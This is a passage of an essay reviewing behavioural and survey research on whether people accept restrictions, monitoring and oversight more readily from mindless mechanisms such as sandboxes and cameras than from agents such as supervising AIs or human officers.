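On average, people would accept a 68 per cent chance of the bad outcome from a marble but only 46 per cent from a person. The difference between the two marble versions was not significant, so it hardly mattered that somebody else was also being paid. Pessimism about strangers doesn't explain the result either, because participants were saying how trustworthy other people would have to be, rather than estimating how trustworthy they were.

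The same equation gives a rough estimate of the effect of betrayal in dollars. The bad outcome must feel worth about 7.65 dollars at a minimum probability of 0.32, and about 4.15 dollars at 0.54. So the 8 dollars felt worth about 3.50 less when a person had chosen to leave the decision maker with it. This assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount and that the good outcome feels the same in both versions.

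Bohnet and Zeckhauser considered other explanations. People may dislike handing control to someone else, having to judge a stranger's character, or owing their winnings to somebody's kindness. They think a dislike of betrayal fits better, because employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who abuse their trust, which the alternatives don't predict. Whether people dislike betrayal or loss of control makes little difference for oversight, because both imply that people would rather depend on a mechanism than on somebody's decision.

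Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, later found the same tendency in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. The result may depend on how the question is asked, though. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *How to explain risky choices in trust games*, told people the odds and asked for a yes or no. When the odds were poor, more people gambled on a person than on a lottery with the same odds. They suggest this is because people feel obliged to treat a stranger as trustworthy. If so, betrayal aversion could be stronger towards an AI than towards a person, because few people would worry about insulting an AI.

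The trust game differs from most AI oversight in two ways. The second participant earned 7 dollars more by betraying the decision maker, while a supervising AI gains nothing by blocking a harmless command. The decision maker also chose to rely on that participant, whereas a developer may have had no say in whether the company installed a supervisor. A developer who never agreed to trust the supervisor would find it hard to feel betrayed by it.

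### Can an AI betray anyone?

Vanneste and Puranam (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, argue that the more agency people see in an AI, the more betrayal aversion they apply to it. A navigation program that picks a bad route has malfunctioned, but if it seems to have weighed the options and chosen that route anyway, the driver may feel let down. People who expect to feel that way will be slower to trust the program.

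They also argue that people tend to think a more agentic AI is more capable, which makes them trust it more, and that the more agency people see in an AI, the more they care whether the AI itself is trustworthy and the less they care about its designer. Making an AI seem more agentic could therefore raise or lower trust overall. Li and colleagues cite the paper as showing that people experience more betrayal aversion when they see AI as an agent, but the paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

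A direct test would repeat the marble experiment with an AI as the second participant and vary how agentic the AI seemed. The nearest evidence comes from games that compare an AI with a person, and it is mixed. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes an experiment in which players risked losing coins to an opponent. They risked more when they believed the opponent was an AI than when they believed it was human, although both were programs. The experimenters suggested this was because the supposed AI seemed to have no feelings and behaved more consistently. The result fits Vanneste and Puranam's argument, but a preference for predictability would explain it equally well.

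In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people trusted an AI less than a person when the AI decided on another participant's behalf. They also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). People who expect less back from an AI will trust it less even if betrayal doesn't bother them, so these results don't rule out the argument that humans provoke more betrayal aversion because they have more agency. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method, unlike an ordinary trust game, separates expectations from betrayal aversion by asking people what odds they would need before trusting.

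### Unfair offers from people, computers and chance

In the ultimatum game, which Morewedge also used, both players get nothing if the responder rejects the proposer's offer. Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, asked people for the smallest share of 10 dollars they would accept. On average, they wanted nearly 3 dollars when the proposer stood to keep the rest, about 2 dollars when a third person with nothing to gain set the division, and a little over 1 dollar when a random device set it.

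The third person is the best stand-in for a supervising AI, because both choose without profiting from the choice. About half of the difference between the proposer and the random device disappeared when the person choosing had nothing to gain, and the rest disappeared when nobody was choosing. If people respond to safeguards the same way, they would resent a disinterested supervisor less than a self-interested one but more than a sandbox. This is some of the better indirect evidence for the hypothesis, although it concerns human choosers and small sums.

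Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, replaced the random device with a computer. They introduced 19 participants to ten partners, then scanned the participants' brains while they responded to offers. Ten offers appeared with a partner's photograph and ten with a picture of a computer. The two sets of offers were identical because the experimenters had secretly scripted the human offers too. Participants refused about half of the $2 offers and about 60 per cent of the $1 offers that seemed to come from people. They refused significantly fewer when the same offers came from the computer.

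The anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, also responded more strongly to unfair offers from people than to unfair offers from the computer. Participants whose insula responded more strongly refused more offers. The sample was small, and each participant saw each of these amounts only twice from each kind of partner, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

People may accept an unfair offer from a computer even if they mind it as much as one from a person. Refusing costs the responder money and makes sense mainly as a way to punish the proposer, but a computer has no use for the 8 dollars it would lose. Similarly, a developer might put up with a sandbox without complaint because there is nobody to argue with. Researchers who counted complaints would record this as acceptance, but they might not if they asked developers whether they were willing to work under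 the sandbox.

The machine's advantage also seems to depend on whether it acts for a person. In the 2024 experiments, a generative AI made offers on behalf of another participant. The lowest offer people would accept from the AI averaged 4.17, almost the same as the 4.12 they wanted from a human, whereas Blount's and Sanfey's results suggested it would be clearly lower. One possible explanation is that the other participant would have profited from a low offer, while nobody profited from the offers made by Sanfey's computer. However, the type of machine and the method also differed.

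### A limit imposed by somebody who could have trusted you

Unlike an unfair offer, which takes money away, a safeguard limits what people can do. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this kind of limit directly. One participant, here called the worker, received 120 points and decided how many to give up. The other, the employer, received two points for each point given up. Before the worker decided, the employer could require a minimum or leave the choice entirely to the worker.

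A required minimum forces selfish workers, who would otherwise give nothing, to give something, but most workers gave less when the employer required one. With a minimum of 5 points, workers gave about 12 on average, compared with about 25 when left free. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 17, compared with about 23. With a minimum of 20, the averages were nearly equal, because the selfish workers had to give enough to make up for what the others held back. A low minimum was therefore worse for the employer than either a high minimum or none.

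Most of the workers who had reacted badly said that the requirement signalled distrust. Kosfeld and Falk checked this with a version in which the rules of the experiment, rather than the employer, set the minimum of 10. Workers gave more in this version than when an employer had chosen the minimum. Because the limit was the same in both versions, this is the closest of the classic experiments to testing whether a restriction is easier to accept when nobody in the relationship has chosen it.

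In *Hidden costs of control* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the earlier experiment's low and medium minimums with 476 people in four samples. They mostly found smaller hidden costs than the earlier experiment had, and these usually didn't outweigh the benefits of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from laboratories in different countries as mixed, both on how many people are averse to control and on whether their reaction outweighs its benefits. They suggest that a country's institutions may affect how its people respond.

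In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini examined why people react badly to control by comparing control by the employer with control by a third party who didn't share in the employer's earnings. The aversion largely disappeared when the third party was in control. This suggests that workers were reacting to the employer's distrust, since a dislike of losing their freedom should have applied whoever took it away.

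This matters for the hypothesis because the third party was a person, with as much agency as the employer. A supervising AI that applied the same standard to everyone might provoke little resentment for the same reason. A sandbox could provoke a lot of it if a company put it around one developer's agent just after that developer had made a mistake. This may also help explain why some people resist monitoring. But a limit on a coding agent restricts the developer only indirectly, so developers may see less distrust in it than in a limit on their own work.

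### Restrictions that might not last

Psychologists have two contradictory theories about how people respond to losing a freedom. According to one, people show reactance, meaning they feel threatened, want the forbidden thing more and resist. According to the other, they rationalise, telling themselves that the restriction is a good idea or that they never much wanted the freedom. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that people rationalise definite restrictions and resist those that might not take effect.

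In their first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. A control group read nothing more. The others also read that the government had decided to lower the limits. Some were told that this would definitely happen, and the rest that it would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with the control group, students who thought the change was definite liked it more, and those who thought it was likely tended to like it less. Both effects came from frequent drivers. Neither message clearly affected the attitudes of people who seldom drove and had little to lose.

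The students might have reasoned that a law still facing a vote must have something wrong with it. The second study tested this with 258 US residents who read about a ban on phone use while driving, half of them about a US ban and half about an Indian one. If an uncertain vote makes a law look bad, it should do so in either country. But the certainty of the ban affected attitudes to phone use while driving only when the ban was American. Those who expected a definite ban played down the importance of using a phone while driving, while those who thought the ban might fail played it up. A small chance of failure had about the same effect as a larger one.

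The overall pattern in the second study is clear, but some of the individual comparisons are weaker than they look. Laurin and colleagues report three degrees of freedom for comparisons between two groups. This number affects how strong a result appears, and it would normally be one here. If that is an error and the rest of the calculation is right, two of the three comparisons with the control group narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold (p of about 0.06 and 0.10). The groups were also small, with about 25 people each in the first study and 32 in the second.

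In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that fighting a restriction that can't be changed is wasted effort, so people do better to give up. If there is a chance of beating it, wanting the forbidden thing more motivates them to fight.

A government imposed the restriction in every version that included one, so these experiments varied how certain the restriction was, not whether an agent imposed it. A sandbox is easier to accept only if it is definite. If a developer can switch it off, or knows that a colleague got an exemption, it is the kind of restriction that people resist, even though it has no mind. A supervising AI bound by a written code could be entirely definite. If it always stops the same actions and makes no exceptions, people might accept it as they would a sandbox.

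Discretion is more of a problem than agency here. The pharmacist whose third wording got past the filter has learned that persistence can work, and will probably try harder next time. People learn the same thing from a supervisor that listens to arguments. Yet listening is also a supervisor's main advantage over a rigid limit. It makes the supervisor fairer in unusual cases, but may make people resist it more in ordinary ones.

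Attention to a restriction also affects whether people accept it. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. A sandbox that a developer seldom runs into, or a supervising AI that seldom steps in, may be easy to accept for this reason alone. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise every definite restriction, such as a government's sudden announcement that it will arrange all marriages.

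### Planning around a rule and planning around a mind

People can plan around a fixed rule even if they dislike it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, based an argument about powerful AI on this point in a 2009 blog post, "Free to Optimize". He started from the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions. He had once thought this was mere reverence for the past, but came to value it for making the law predictable, so that people can arrange their lives around it.

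Yudkowsky extended the point to an AI far more powerful than humans. He argued that people can learn regular background rules, such as the laws of nature, and use them to steer their own futures. If a powerful mind keeps stepping in to improve particular outcomes, even with good intentions, the results depend more on its choices and less on people's own efforts. He therefore suggested that such an AI might do better to change the background rules than to intervene in individual lives. He was writing about what would make a future worth living in, and offered no data on what people accept.

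Much of this argument concerns predictability, which a supervising AI could also provide, but part of it depends on agency. Suppose a sandbox blocks a coding agent from an outside server, so the developer downloads the dataset beforehand and puts it inside the sandbox. The plan works because the boundary stays where it was. A supervisor with the goal of keeping outside data away from the agent might notice the workaround and block that too. Knowing the supervisor's goal perfectly wouldn't help the developer, because that goal leads it to respond to each new plan.

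A supervisor's ability to adapt to workarounds is often the reason to want one for safety, since a dangerous AI can look for ways around a fixed boundary. But the same ability may threaten the sense of autonomy of people working under the supervisor. An experiment could test this by blocking two groups equally often and predictably, while letting the obstacle adapt to people's workarounds in only one group.

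### The owner behind the rule

The main objection to all these mechanisms is that somebody chose every safeguard. Engineers decide which servers a sandbox allows, and managers decide whether to install it, whereas nobody chose which marble came out of the bowl in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment. If people attribute a sandbox's restrictions to whoever chose them, its lack of a mind may do very little to make those restrictions easier to accept.

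Suppose a company's sandbox blocks a list of servers known to spread malicious software. Developers who run into it may never wonder who wrote the list. If the list also includes a rival AI company's servers, they will probably wonder at once and be angry at their employer. The sandbox has no more agency than before, but people see a different motive behind it. Similarly, Blount's participants wanted more money from a proposer who would profit than from a third person who wouldn't.

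Vanneste and Puranam's argument supports the same conclusion. If people care more about the designer when they see less agency in the AI, replacing a supervising AI with a sandbox shifts their attention to the company. Whether this helps or hurts the company depends on whether people trust it. By the same reasoning, a company could use an agentic overseer to shift blame for its own decisions onto the system.

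People can accept a restriction even when they know who chose it. Laurin's participants knew that their government was behind the new speed limit, and those who thought it was definite still came to like it more. People had also set the odds in the marble experiment, where the experimenters filled the bowl with 29 white marbles and 71 black ones. Participants knew that the probability had been fixed in advance, yet they treated the draw as chance. Perhaps it matters who chose a restriction only when people have a reason to think about it, such as a suspicious motive or a sign of distrust.

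The supervising AI also has an owner, so the objection weakens the hypothesis without refuting it. If people resent both the company and the AI that seems to choose on its behalf, a sandbox still removes one target of resentment. But people might simply resent the company more, leaving the total unchanged. Kosfeld and Falk's experiment gives a reason not to assume that the total would fall. Their minimum was a fixed limit with no mind, and most workers still held back when an employer had chosen to impose it.

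## Do people prefer to be monitored by a machine or by a person?

A supervising AI has to observe what people and programs are doing before it can step in, so anyone who works under one is monitored. Studies of workplace monitoring have reached conflicting results on whether people mind this less when the observer is a machine. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments in which people accepted tracking more readily when only technology did it. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments in which people felt less free and resisted more when an algorithm watched them than when a person did. Monitoring by an algorithm may be easier to accept because an algorithm can't think badly of anyone, but people also doubt that it can understand unusual circumstances, which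 may make them less willing to accept it.

### A badge that reports to an algorithm

In one of Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, 215 business students rated two job offers in the same industry and city, with the same pay and benefits. Both companies tracked employees' social interactions with an electronic badge, but one used an algorithm to analyse the data and the other used a human analyst. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' likelihood of accepting the job averaged 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the analyst. They also expected to worry less about what others thought of them under the algorithm (3.95 against 4.70) and to feel slightly more autonomous (2.71 against 2.29).

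A mediation analysis split the 0.88 gap between the two offers into four parts. Less worry about judgement accounted for 0.32, a stronger sense of autonomy for 0.15, and a path in which less worry strengthened the sense of autonomy for 0.11. The remaining 0.30 was unexplained. Worry about judgement was therefore involved in about half of the gap. As in Bigman and Gray's analyses, these links are only correlations.

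In another experiment, 117 undergraduates made a choice that they believed would affect them. Researchers told them about an app that tracks people while they take a test, and asked whether an algorithm or an analyst should operate it when they came to the laboratory later that week. Both versions supposedly raised performance by 65 per cent and sent feedback by text message, so neither sounded more useful. Seventy-nine per cent of the students chose the algorithm.

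The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people didn't compare it directly with a person. Willingness to accept the algorithm was 1.29 points higher in the app experiment and 0.88 higher for the job offers, but only 0.40 and 0.51 higher in two experiments where separate groups rated one kind of tracking each. In those two experiments, each with more than a thousand participants, even the algorithm's average rating was below the midpoint of the scale. In one of them, participants imagined wearing a smartwatch in an airline's call centre. They expected to feel judged by the algorithm too (5.27 out of 7, against 5.81 for a person), but they thought its feedback would be less biased, which helped to explain why they accepted it more.

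Being monitored at all affected people's attitudes much more than who or what did the monitoring. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,063 people to imagine working at a consulting firm and say whether they liked the situation there. With no monitoring, 82 per cent did. When badge data was analysed, 47 per cent liked the situation if an algorithm did the analysis, 40 per cent if a stranger did and 41 per cent if a co-worker did.

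The comparison with no monitoring may be the most relevant one for a sandbox. A sandbox can enforce its boundaries without anyone studying how a developer works, whereas a supervising AI has to observe the work. If developers see it that way, these results favour the sandbox by a wider margin than they favour algorithms over people. The advantage would shrink if the sandbox logged every blocked connection and a manager read the log. A sandbox also restricts people, which the firm without monitoring did not.

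### An AI that asked for more ideas

Schlund and Zitek put students under surveillance instead of asking them to imagine it. In their second study, 157 students worked in groups on Zoom to think of themes for a theme park. The researchers told them that either a research assistant or an AI would monitor and evaluate their discussion and shared document. In the AI version, the meeting included a participant called "AI Technology Feed", which was just a Zoom account that the researchers had set up.

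After three minutes, each group received a message saying they weren't coming up with enough ideas and should try to produce more. Each student then spent five minutes alone, listing attractions for one part of the park. Students monitored by the supposed AI listed 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by the assistant (d = 0.52). When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 31 per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the other group.

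This comparison didn't isolate the effect of being monitored by an AI, because the human assistant left the meeting, came back and delivered the message aloud, while the AI stayed throughout and sent it in writing. The third study, with 117 students, removed these differences by having both monitors appear as a Zoom account without video, stay for the whole task and send the same written message. Students monitored by the AI again produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7) and felt less autonomy (3.91 against 4.61, d = 0.70). Seven of the 60 students in the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with none of the 57 in the other group.

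Schlund and Zitek treat both the criticism and the shorter lists as resistance, but the shorter lists are ambiguous. Students' sense of autonomy didn't predict how many ideas they had, so some may have found it hard to concentrate while an AI monitored them. The evidence that a weaker sense of autonomy led to the criticism is also thin. Since nobody criticised the human monitor, the statistical model couldn't estimate how much difference the AI would have made if both groups had felt equally autonomous.

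The message itself may have contributed. It arrived at scheduled times regardless of what the students had written, and one student complained that the monitoring wasn't accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, so an undeserved rebuke may do more damage when it comes from a machine.

The students in Schlund and Zitek's study may have resisted the algorithm because it seemed to have a mind, as the hypothesis about oversight would predict, but nobody measured how much agency they saw in it. The "AI Technology Feed" was presented as attending the meeting, watching and complaining, which made it more like an agent than Raveendhran and Fast's badge, whose algorithm worked silently in the background. However, Schlund and Zitek's other two studies found a similar pattern without any such character. In the first, 107 people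 who had experienced surveillance by both algorithms and people recalled one occasion of each. They remembered feeling less autonomy under the algorithm (2.81 against 3.32) and a stronger wish to resist it, for example by gaming or avoiding it. The occasions may also have differed in other ways, such as how much was at stake.

### Feedback for oneself, or evaluation by somebody else

Schlund and Zitek suggest that the purpose of the monitoring reconciles the two sets of results. Suppose a smartwatch counts its owner's walking but misses a bicycle ride. If she wears it to meet her own goal, she can add the ride in her head. If her insurance discount depends on the count, the error costs her money, and she may give up cycling for an activity the watch can detect. A machine's failure to account for context therefore restricts people more when somebody else uses the result. Monitoring people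 only for their own use should help less when the monitor is a person, who may still form an opinion of them.

In their fourth study, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Either an algorithm or a person analysed the calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their own development. Raveendhran and Fast had already run a similar test with 1,101 employed adults, using the badge that tracks social interactions. They told some participants that the data would serve only their personal development, and others that the company would use it for business and personnel decisions. All the averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

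| Measure | Own development: algorithm | Own development: person | Evaluation or decisions: algorithm | Evaluation or decisions: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | 3.18 | 3.03 | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Intention to quit (Schlund and Zitek) | 4.34 | 4.55 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Willingness to accept tracking (Raveendhran and Fast) | 3.28 | 2.81 | 2.91 | 2.59 |

In the telephone sales study, people felt less autonomy when an algorithm, rather than a person, monitored them to evaluate them. When the purpose was their own development, they felt slightly more autonomy under the algorithm, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Intention to quit followed the same pattern, except that the algorithm's disadvantage under evaluation was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The study therefore explains how people can stop minding the algorithm, but not why they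 would prefer it.

The badge experiment fits the explanation less well. People accepted the algorithm more than the person for both purposes, and the gap didn't depend reliably on the purpose. The experiment had a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of purpose as large as the one on the sense of autonomy in the telephone study.

The two studies described the algorithm's role differently, which may matter more than purpose. In the badge experiment, the algorithm analysed the data and the company made the decisions, whereas in the telephone study the algorithm's analysis was itself the evaluation. Perhaps people don't mind being monitored by a machine as long as somebody else decides what to do with the results. This would fit Bigman and Gray's finding that most people would let a computer advise a surgeon but not replace one. Raveendhran and Fast say that employees who accept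 tracking by technology may still object to technology making personnel decisions on its own. An experiment could test this explanation by separately varying who monitors and who decides.

A supervising AI that cancels commands does both. Its purpose can't be purely developmental either, because cancelling a command has consequences whatever the company says the system is for. A supervisor that only showed developers private warnings would be closer to the feedback conditions. Schlund and Zitek warn that the backlash may be extensive if a company presents surveillance as developmental and then uses it to evaluate people.

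### Judgement without context

Schlund and Zitek think people feel less free when an algorithm monitors them because they expect it to misinterpret unusual behaviour. They quote a student whose university used software to detect cheating: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." A human invigilator might recognise that a student who stretched or glanced out of the window wasn't cheating. But their experiments didn't measure whether people expected algorithms to make such mistakes.

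van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, did measure something close to it. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs through online platforms, at three points in time. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance trusted the platform less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy. These attitudes in turn predicted whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

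The researchers also asked about decontextualisation, which means judging work without regard to the circumstances in which it was done. Where workers perceived more of this, surveillance did more damage to trust and fairness but raised less concern about privacy, presumably because a system that ignores workers' circumstances seems less intrusive. The same trade-off applies to a supervising AI. The more information it has about why a developer ran a command, the more fairly it can judge the command, but the more it has to find out about the developer.

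The survey didn't compare algorithms with human supervisors, and its results are correlations. A worker the platform had treated badly might report more surveillance, less fairness and less attention to context.

### Speed cameras and police officers

Research on procedural justice, the fairness of the way an authority reaches and carries out its decisions, finds that drivers often don't prefer speed cameras to police officers. If they mainly disliked other people's judgement, they should prefer the camera, which applies the same threshold to every passing car without anyone judging the driver. Researchers usually divide procedural justice into four parts: whether people can give their side of the story (voice), whether the authority treats everyone alike (neutrality), whether it treats them with respect, and whether its motives are trustworthy.

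In *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, Wells (2008) studied British drivers caught by speed cameras. According to the summary in *Camera or cop* (Truelove, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the drivers thought the cameras unfair even though cameras guarantee consistent treatment. They wanted enforcement to take account of their circumstances and driving ability, and they resented having no person to deal with. They preferred police officers, largely because officers can use discretion.

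These drivers had an obvious interest in discretion, since each might have hoped to be the exception. *Speed limit enforcement as perceived by offenders* (Corbett and Grayson, 2010) has the same problem. It analysed comments that British drivers with penalty points had added, unprompted, to the end of a questionnaire. Many called camera enforcement unfair, but people who volunteer comments are probably angrier than those who don't.

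Truelove and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 292 drivers, few of whom had been fined for using a phone at the wheel. The drivers imagined receiving such a fine, first from an officer and then through a camera, and rated both on scales from 1 to 5. They rated the officer as fairer (4.12 against 3.87, d = 0.22) and expected the officer to listen more (d = 0.30) and treat them with more respect (d = 0.34). They were also more confident that the officer would make the right decision (d = 0.30). These differences are small. Many participants were probably students, since the researchers recruited partly through universities.

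AI searches the phone camera's images for drivers holding phones, and a person checks each suspected offence before a fine goes out. This human review evidently didn't make drivers feel as respected as a roadside conversation would.

The survey only partly supports the explanation that the officer has an advantage because nobody can argue with a camera. Drivers rated the officer higher on listening, and with a camera nobody listens before the decision. But they saw no difference between the officer and the camera in their opportunity to express their views (p = 0.81), perhaps because they were thinking of court, where a driver can contest either kind of fine.

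Interviews with 26 Queensland police officers, in the same paper, suggest that being heard may matter even when it doesn't change the outcome. The officers said they routinely asked drivers whether there was an emergency. When one driver claimed that his mother-in-law had just died, the officer asked for her name and the hospital, and the driver gave up and asked for the ticket. Several officers said they never let drivers off with a warning for phone use, because police rules class it as a life-or-death offence. Others said they judged unclear cases individually, such as a driver using a map in stationary traffic. So officers may listen to drivers without showing them much leniency.

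People's reactions to cameras can change even when enforcement stays automatic. In *How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy*, 1,168 Australian drivers judged visible cameras fairer and more effective than hidden ones. Both kinds are machines with equally little mind, so perceived agency is unlikely to explain the difference. A hidden camera gives no warning, and drivers may also take it as a sign that the authorities want to catch them rather than slow them down. Truelove and colleagues interviewed officers, some of whom worried that the public would see phone-detection cameras as a way to raise revenue.

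The other finding comes from a randomised trial in Australia, the *Queensland Speeding Engagement Trial* (2017), which tested a letter based on the principles of procedural justice and sent with speed camera fines. Truelove and colleagues report that drivers over 25 who received the letter were 11 per cent less likely to commit another speeding offence in the next year than drivers in the control group. The letter gave nobody an exception. This result measures compliance, though, and drivers may have slowed down without liking the cameras any better.

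### Limiters that warn, yield or hold firm

With a speed camera, a driver can still speed but is punished afterwards. A speed limiter acts on the car itself, so it is more like a sandbox. Some limiters only warn the driver, some hold the speed down unless the driver overrides them, and some can't be overridden.

Suppose a father is driving a child with a severe allergic reaction to hospital. He can ignore a speed warning or override a limiter that has an override. A limiter without one holds him to the speed limit, and there is nobody he can persuade to make an exception. None of these devices would judge him for speeding, and none has any discretion, but the first two let him use his own.

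Experiments on limiters could therefore separate the effects of discretion from those of mind better than comparisons between cameras and officers can. Li and colleagues found that people accept advisory AI more readily than AI that acts on its own, which suggests that drivers would prefer the warning. Predictions about the other two are less clear. An override lets drivers deal with emergencies, but Laurin and colleagues' work suggests that people come to terms more easily with a restriction they can't escape. If the car reported every override to an insurer or employer, drivers would have discretion but again have to worry about somebody's judgement.

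### Moderators on social media

Social media companies use both people and software to decide which posts to remove. Experiments on moderation usually show participants the same decision and vary only who supposedly made it, so they isolate the effect of the decision-maker better than most research on cameras does. Their results are more favourable to machines, but not consistently.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 US Facebook users posts that an earlier group had disagreed about. Each participant saw four posts, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. Participants rated the legitimacy of each process on five questions, such as whether it could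 be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The total score had a range of 20 points.

Participants rated the experts 1.8 points higher than the algorithm on legitimacy, but their ratings of the algorithm and the human contractor did not reliably differ. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Moving from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement raised legitimacy by about 7.4 points, four times the gap between the experts and the algorithm. People will usually disagree with a safeguard's decision to block their work, so they may rate any safeguard poorly just afterwards.

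Participants then chose which of the four was the most and least impartial, and which was the most and least trustworthy. Fifty-one per cent chose the algorithm as the most impartial, and their most common reason was that it has no beliefs or agenda of its own. Only 30 per cent chose it as the most trustworthy, while 34 per cent chose it as the least. Half of those who trusted it least said that it lacked human ways of thinking, such as a grasp of nuance. People evidently see the absence of a mind as an advantage when they worry about bias and a drawback when they worry about misunderstanding.

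Misunderstanding should matter less when a case is clear, and one experiment supports this. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports that researchers invited nearly 400 people to try a site presented to them as a new social media platform. Participants saw a harassing comment, either clear or ambiguous, that was moderated by AI, other users or an unnamed source. They questioned the AI's decisions and accountability more than those of the other moderators, but only when the comment was ambiguous. If people objected to AI moderators simply because they are machines, they should have objected in the clear cases too.

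Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants found algorithms more transparent than human moderators, especially when nobody explained why a post had been removed. The researchers had expected the opposite, since hardly anyone knows how the algorithms work. Participants may have assumed that a machine was applying a rule, while an unexplained human decision could have any motive.

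However, when the notice referred users to the site's general guidelines, they trusted the moderation less and thought the outcome less fair. A notice that quotes the specific rule, like the one the pharmacist saw in the paracetamol example, might do better because users wouldn't have to work out what they did wrong.

Other experiments have found little difference in how people judge human and automated moderators. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites several in which the type of moderator had no significant effect on perceived fairness, transparency or trust. Molina and Sundar compared moderation by AI, humans and both together in *When AI moderates online content*. Penn State, where Sundar works, reports that people trusted the AI as much as they trusted human moderators.

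People may show no preference on average because opposite reactions cancel out. In a study of 676 Americans by Molina and Sundar, people who distrusted other people were more inclined to trust AI moderation. So were conservatives, possibly because they distrust social media companies. Molina suggests emphasising human involvement to people who think poorly of machines and the machine's accuracy to people who think well of them. A system that combines human and machine moderation would then reassure some users and worry others.

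The contrast with speed cameras probably arises partly because the studies asked people in different situations. Pan et al. and Gonçalves et al. asked bystanders, who had lost nothing when a post was removed, while Wells studied people who had a fine to pay. Bystanders have good reason to want everyone treated alike, but a person facing a penalty wants somebody to consider the details of their case.

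### Mind, discretion and appeal

Comparisons between monitoring by a machine and by a person usually change three things at once. The machine can't think badly of people, it can't make allowances for them, and they can't reason with it. AI safeguards vary in how they combine these features. The table gives a plausible guess at how a developer would see the four kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Might it think badly of the developer? | Can it make an exception? | Can the developer argue with it? |
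|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No | No | No, only with whoever maintains it |
| Trained classifier | Probably not | It may let an unusual case through, but not as a favour | No, though rewording a request may work |
| Supervising AI bound by a written code | Possibly | No | It may listen, but it can't give way |
| Supervising AI with discretion | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

Of this evidence, the findings on fear of judgement support the hypothesis most directly. Raveendhran and Fast argue that monitoring by algorithms appeals to people because nobody is there to think badly of them. They also expect that human-like features, which often make technology more attractive, would make people uncomfortable with technology that monitors them. Their experiments didn't include a human-like machine, so we can only extrapolate that people would fear judgement from a supervising AI more than from a sandbox.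 People may also assume that their manager will see whatever the AI detects, and so fear the manager's opinion however little mind they see in the AI.

The evidence on discretion favours the supervising AI, at least in unusual cases. Crowdworkers' complaints about missing context, drivers' complaints about cameras and doubts about AI moderators in ambiguous cases all concern a failure to consider circumstances. But these people were judging machines they thought could not understand context, and they may think differently of a language model, which can read an explanation. Schlund and Zitek ran their studies before ChatGPT was released and say that later technology could change the results.

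The evidence on appeal is weaker. Wells's drivers wanted a person to deal with, but the drivers in the phone survey saw no difference in their chance to express their views. In Pan's experiment, only two of the 28 participants who trusted the algorithm most made their support conditional on being able to appeal to a human. Appeal is the easiest of the three to add to a sandbox, since a company can give developers someone to contact without changing how the sandbox works.

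A developer working late might need a package from a server that the sandbox blocks. A supervising AI could read her explanation and allow the download, but it would also have read her three hours of confused attempts before that. The sandbox wouldn't judge the attempts, but it would block the download regardless of her reason, so she couldn't finish that night. Her preference may depend on whether she is more embarrassed by the attempts or more anxious about the deadline. Researchers could test this by giving people either an embarrassing task or one that needs an exception, and letting them choose which safeguard to work under.

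## What does the public say about who should oversee AI?

In polls, large majorities want AI oversight, and most people want humans to stay in control. But pollsters usually ask which institution should be responsible, or whether a human should make the final decision. There appears to be no published poll or experiment in which people compare a supervising AI with a fixed limit doing the same job, and this is the central gap in the evidence on the hypothesis.

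Americans are wary of AI in general. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that half of US adults said they were worried about it in summer 2026. Earlier that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17 per cent expected a positive one.

### Which institutions people trust

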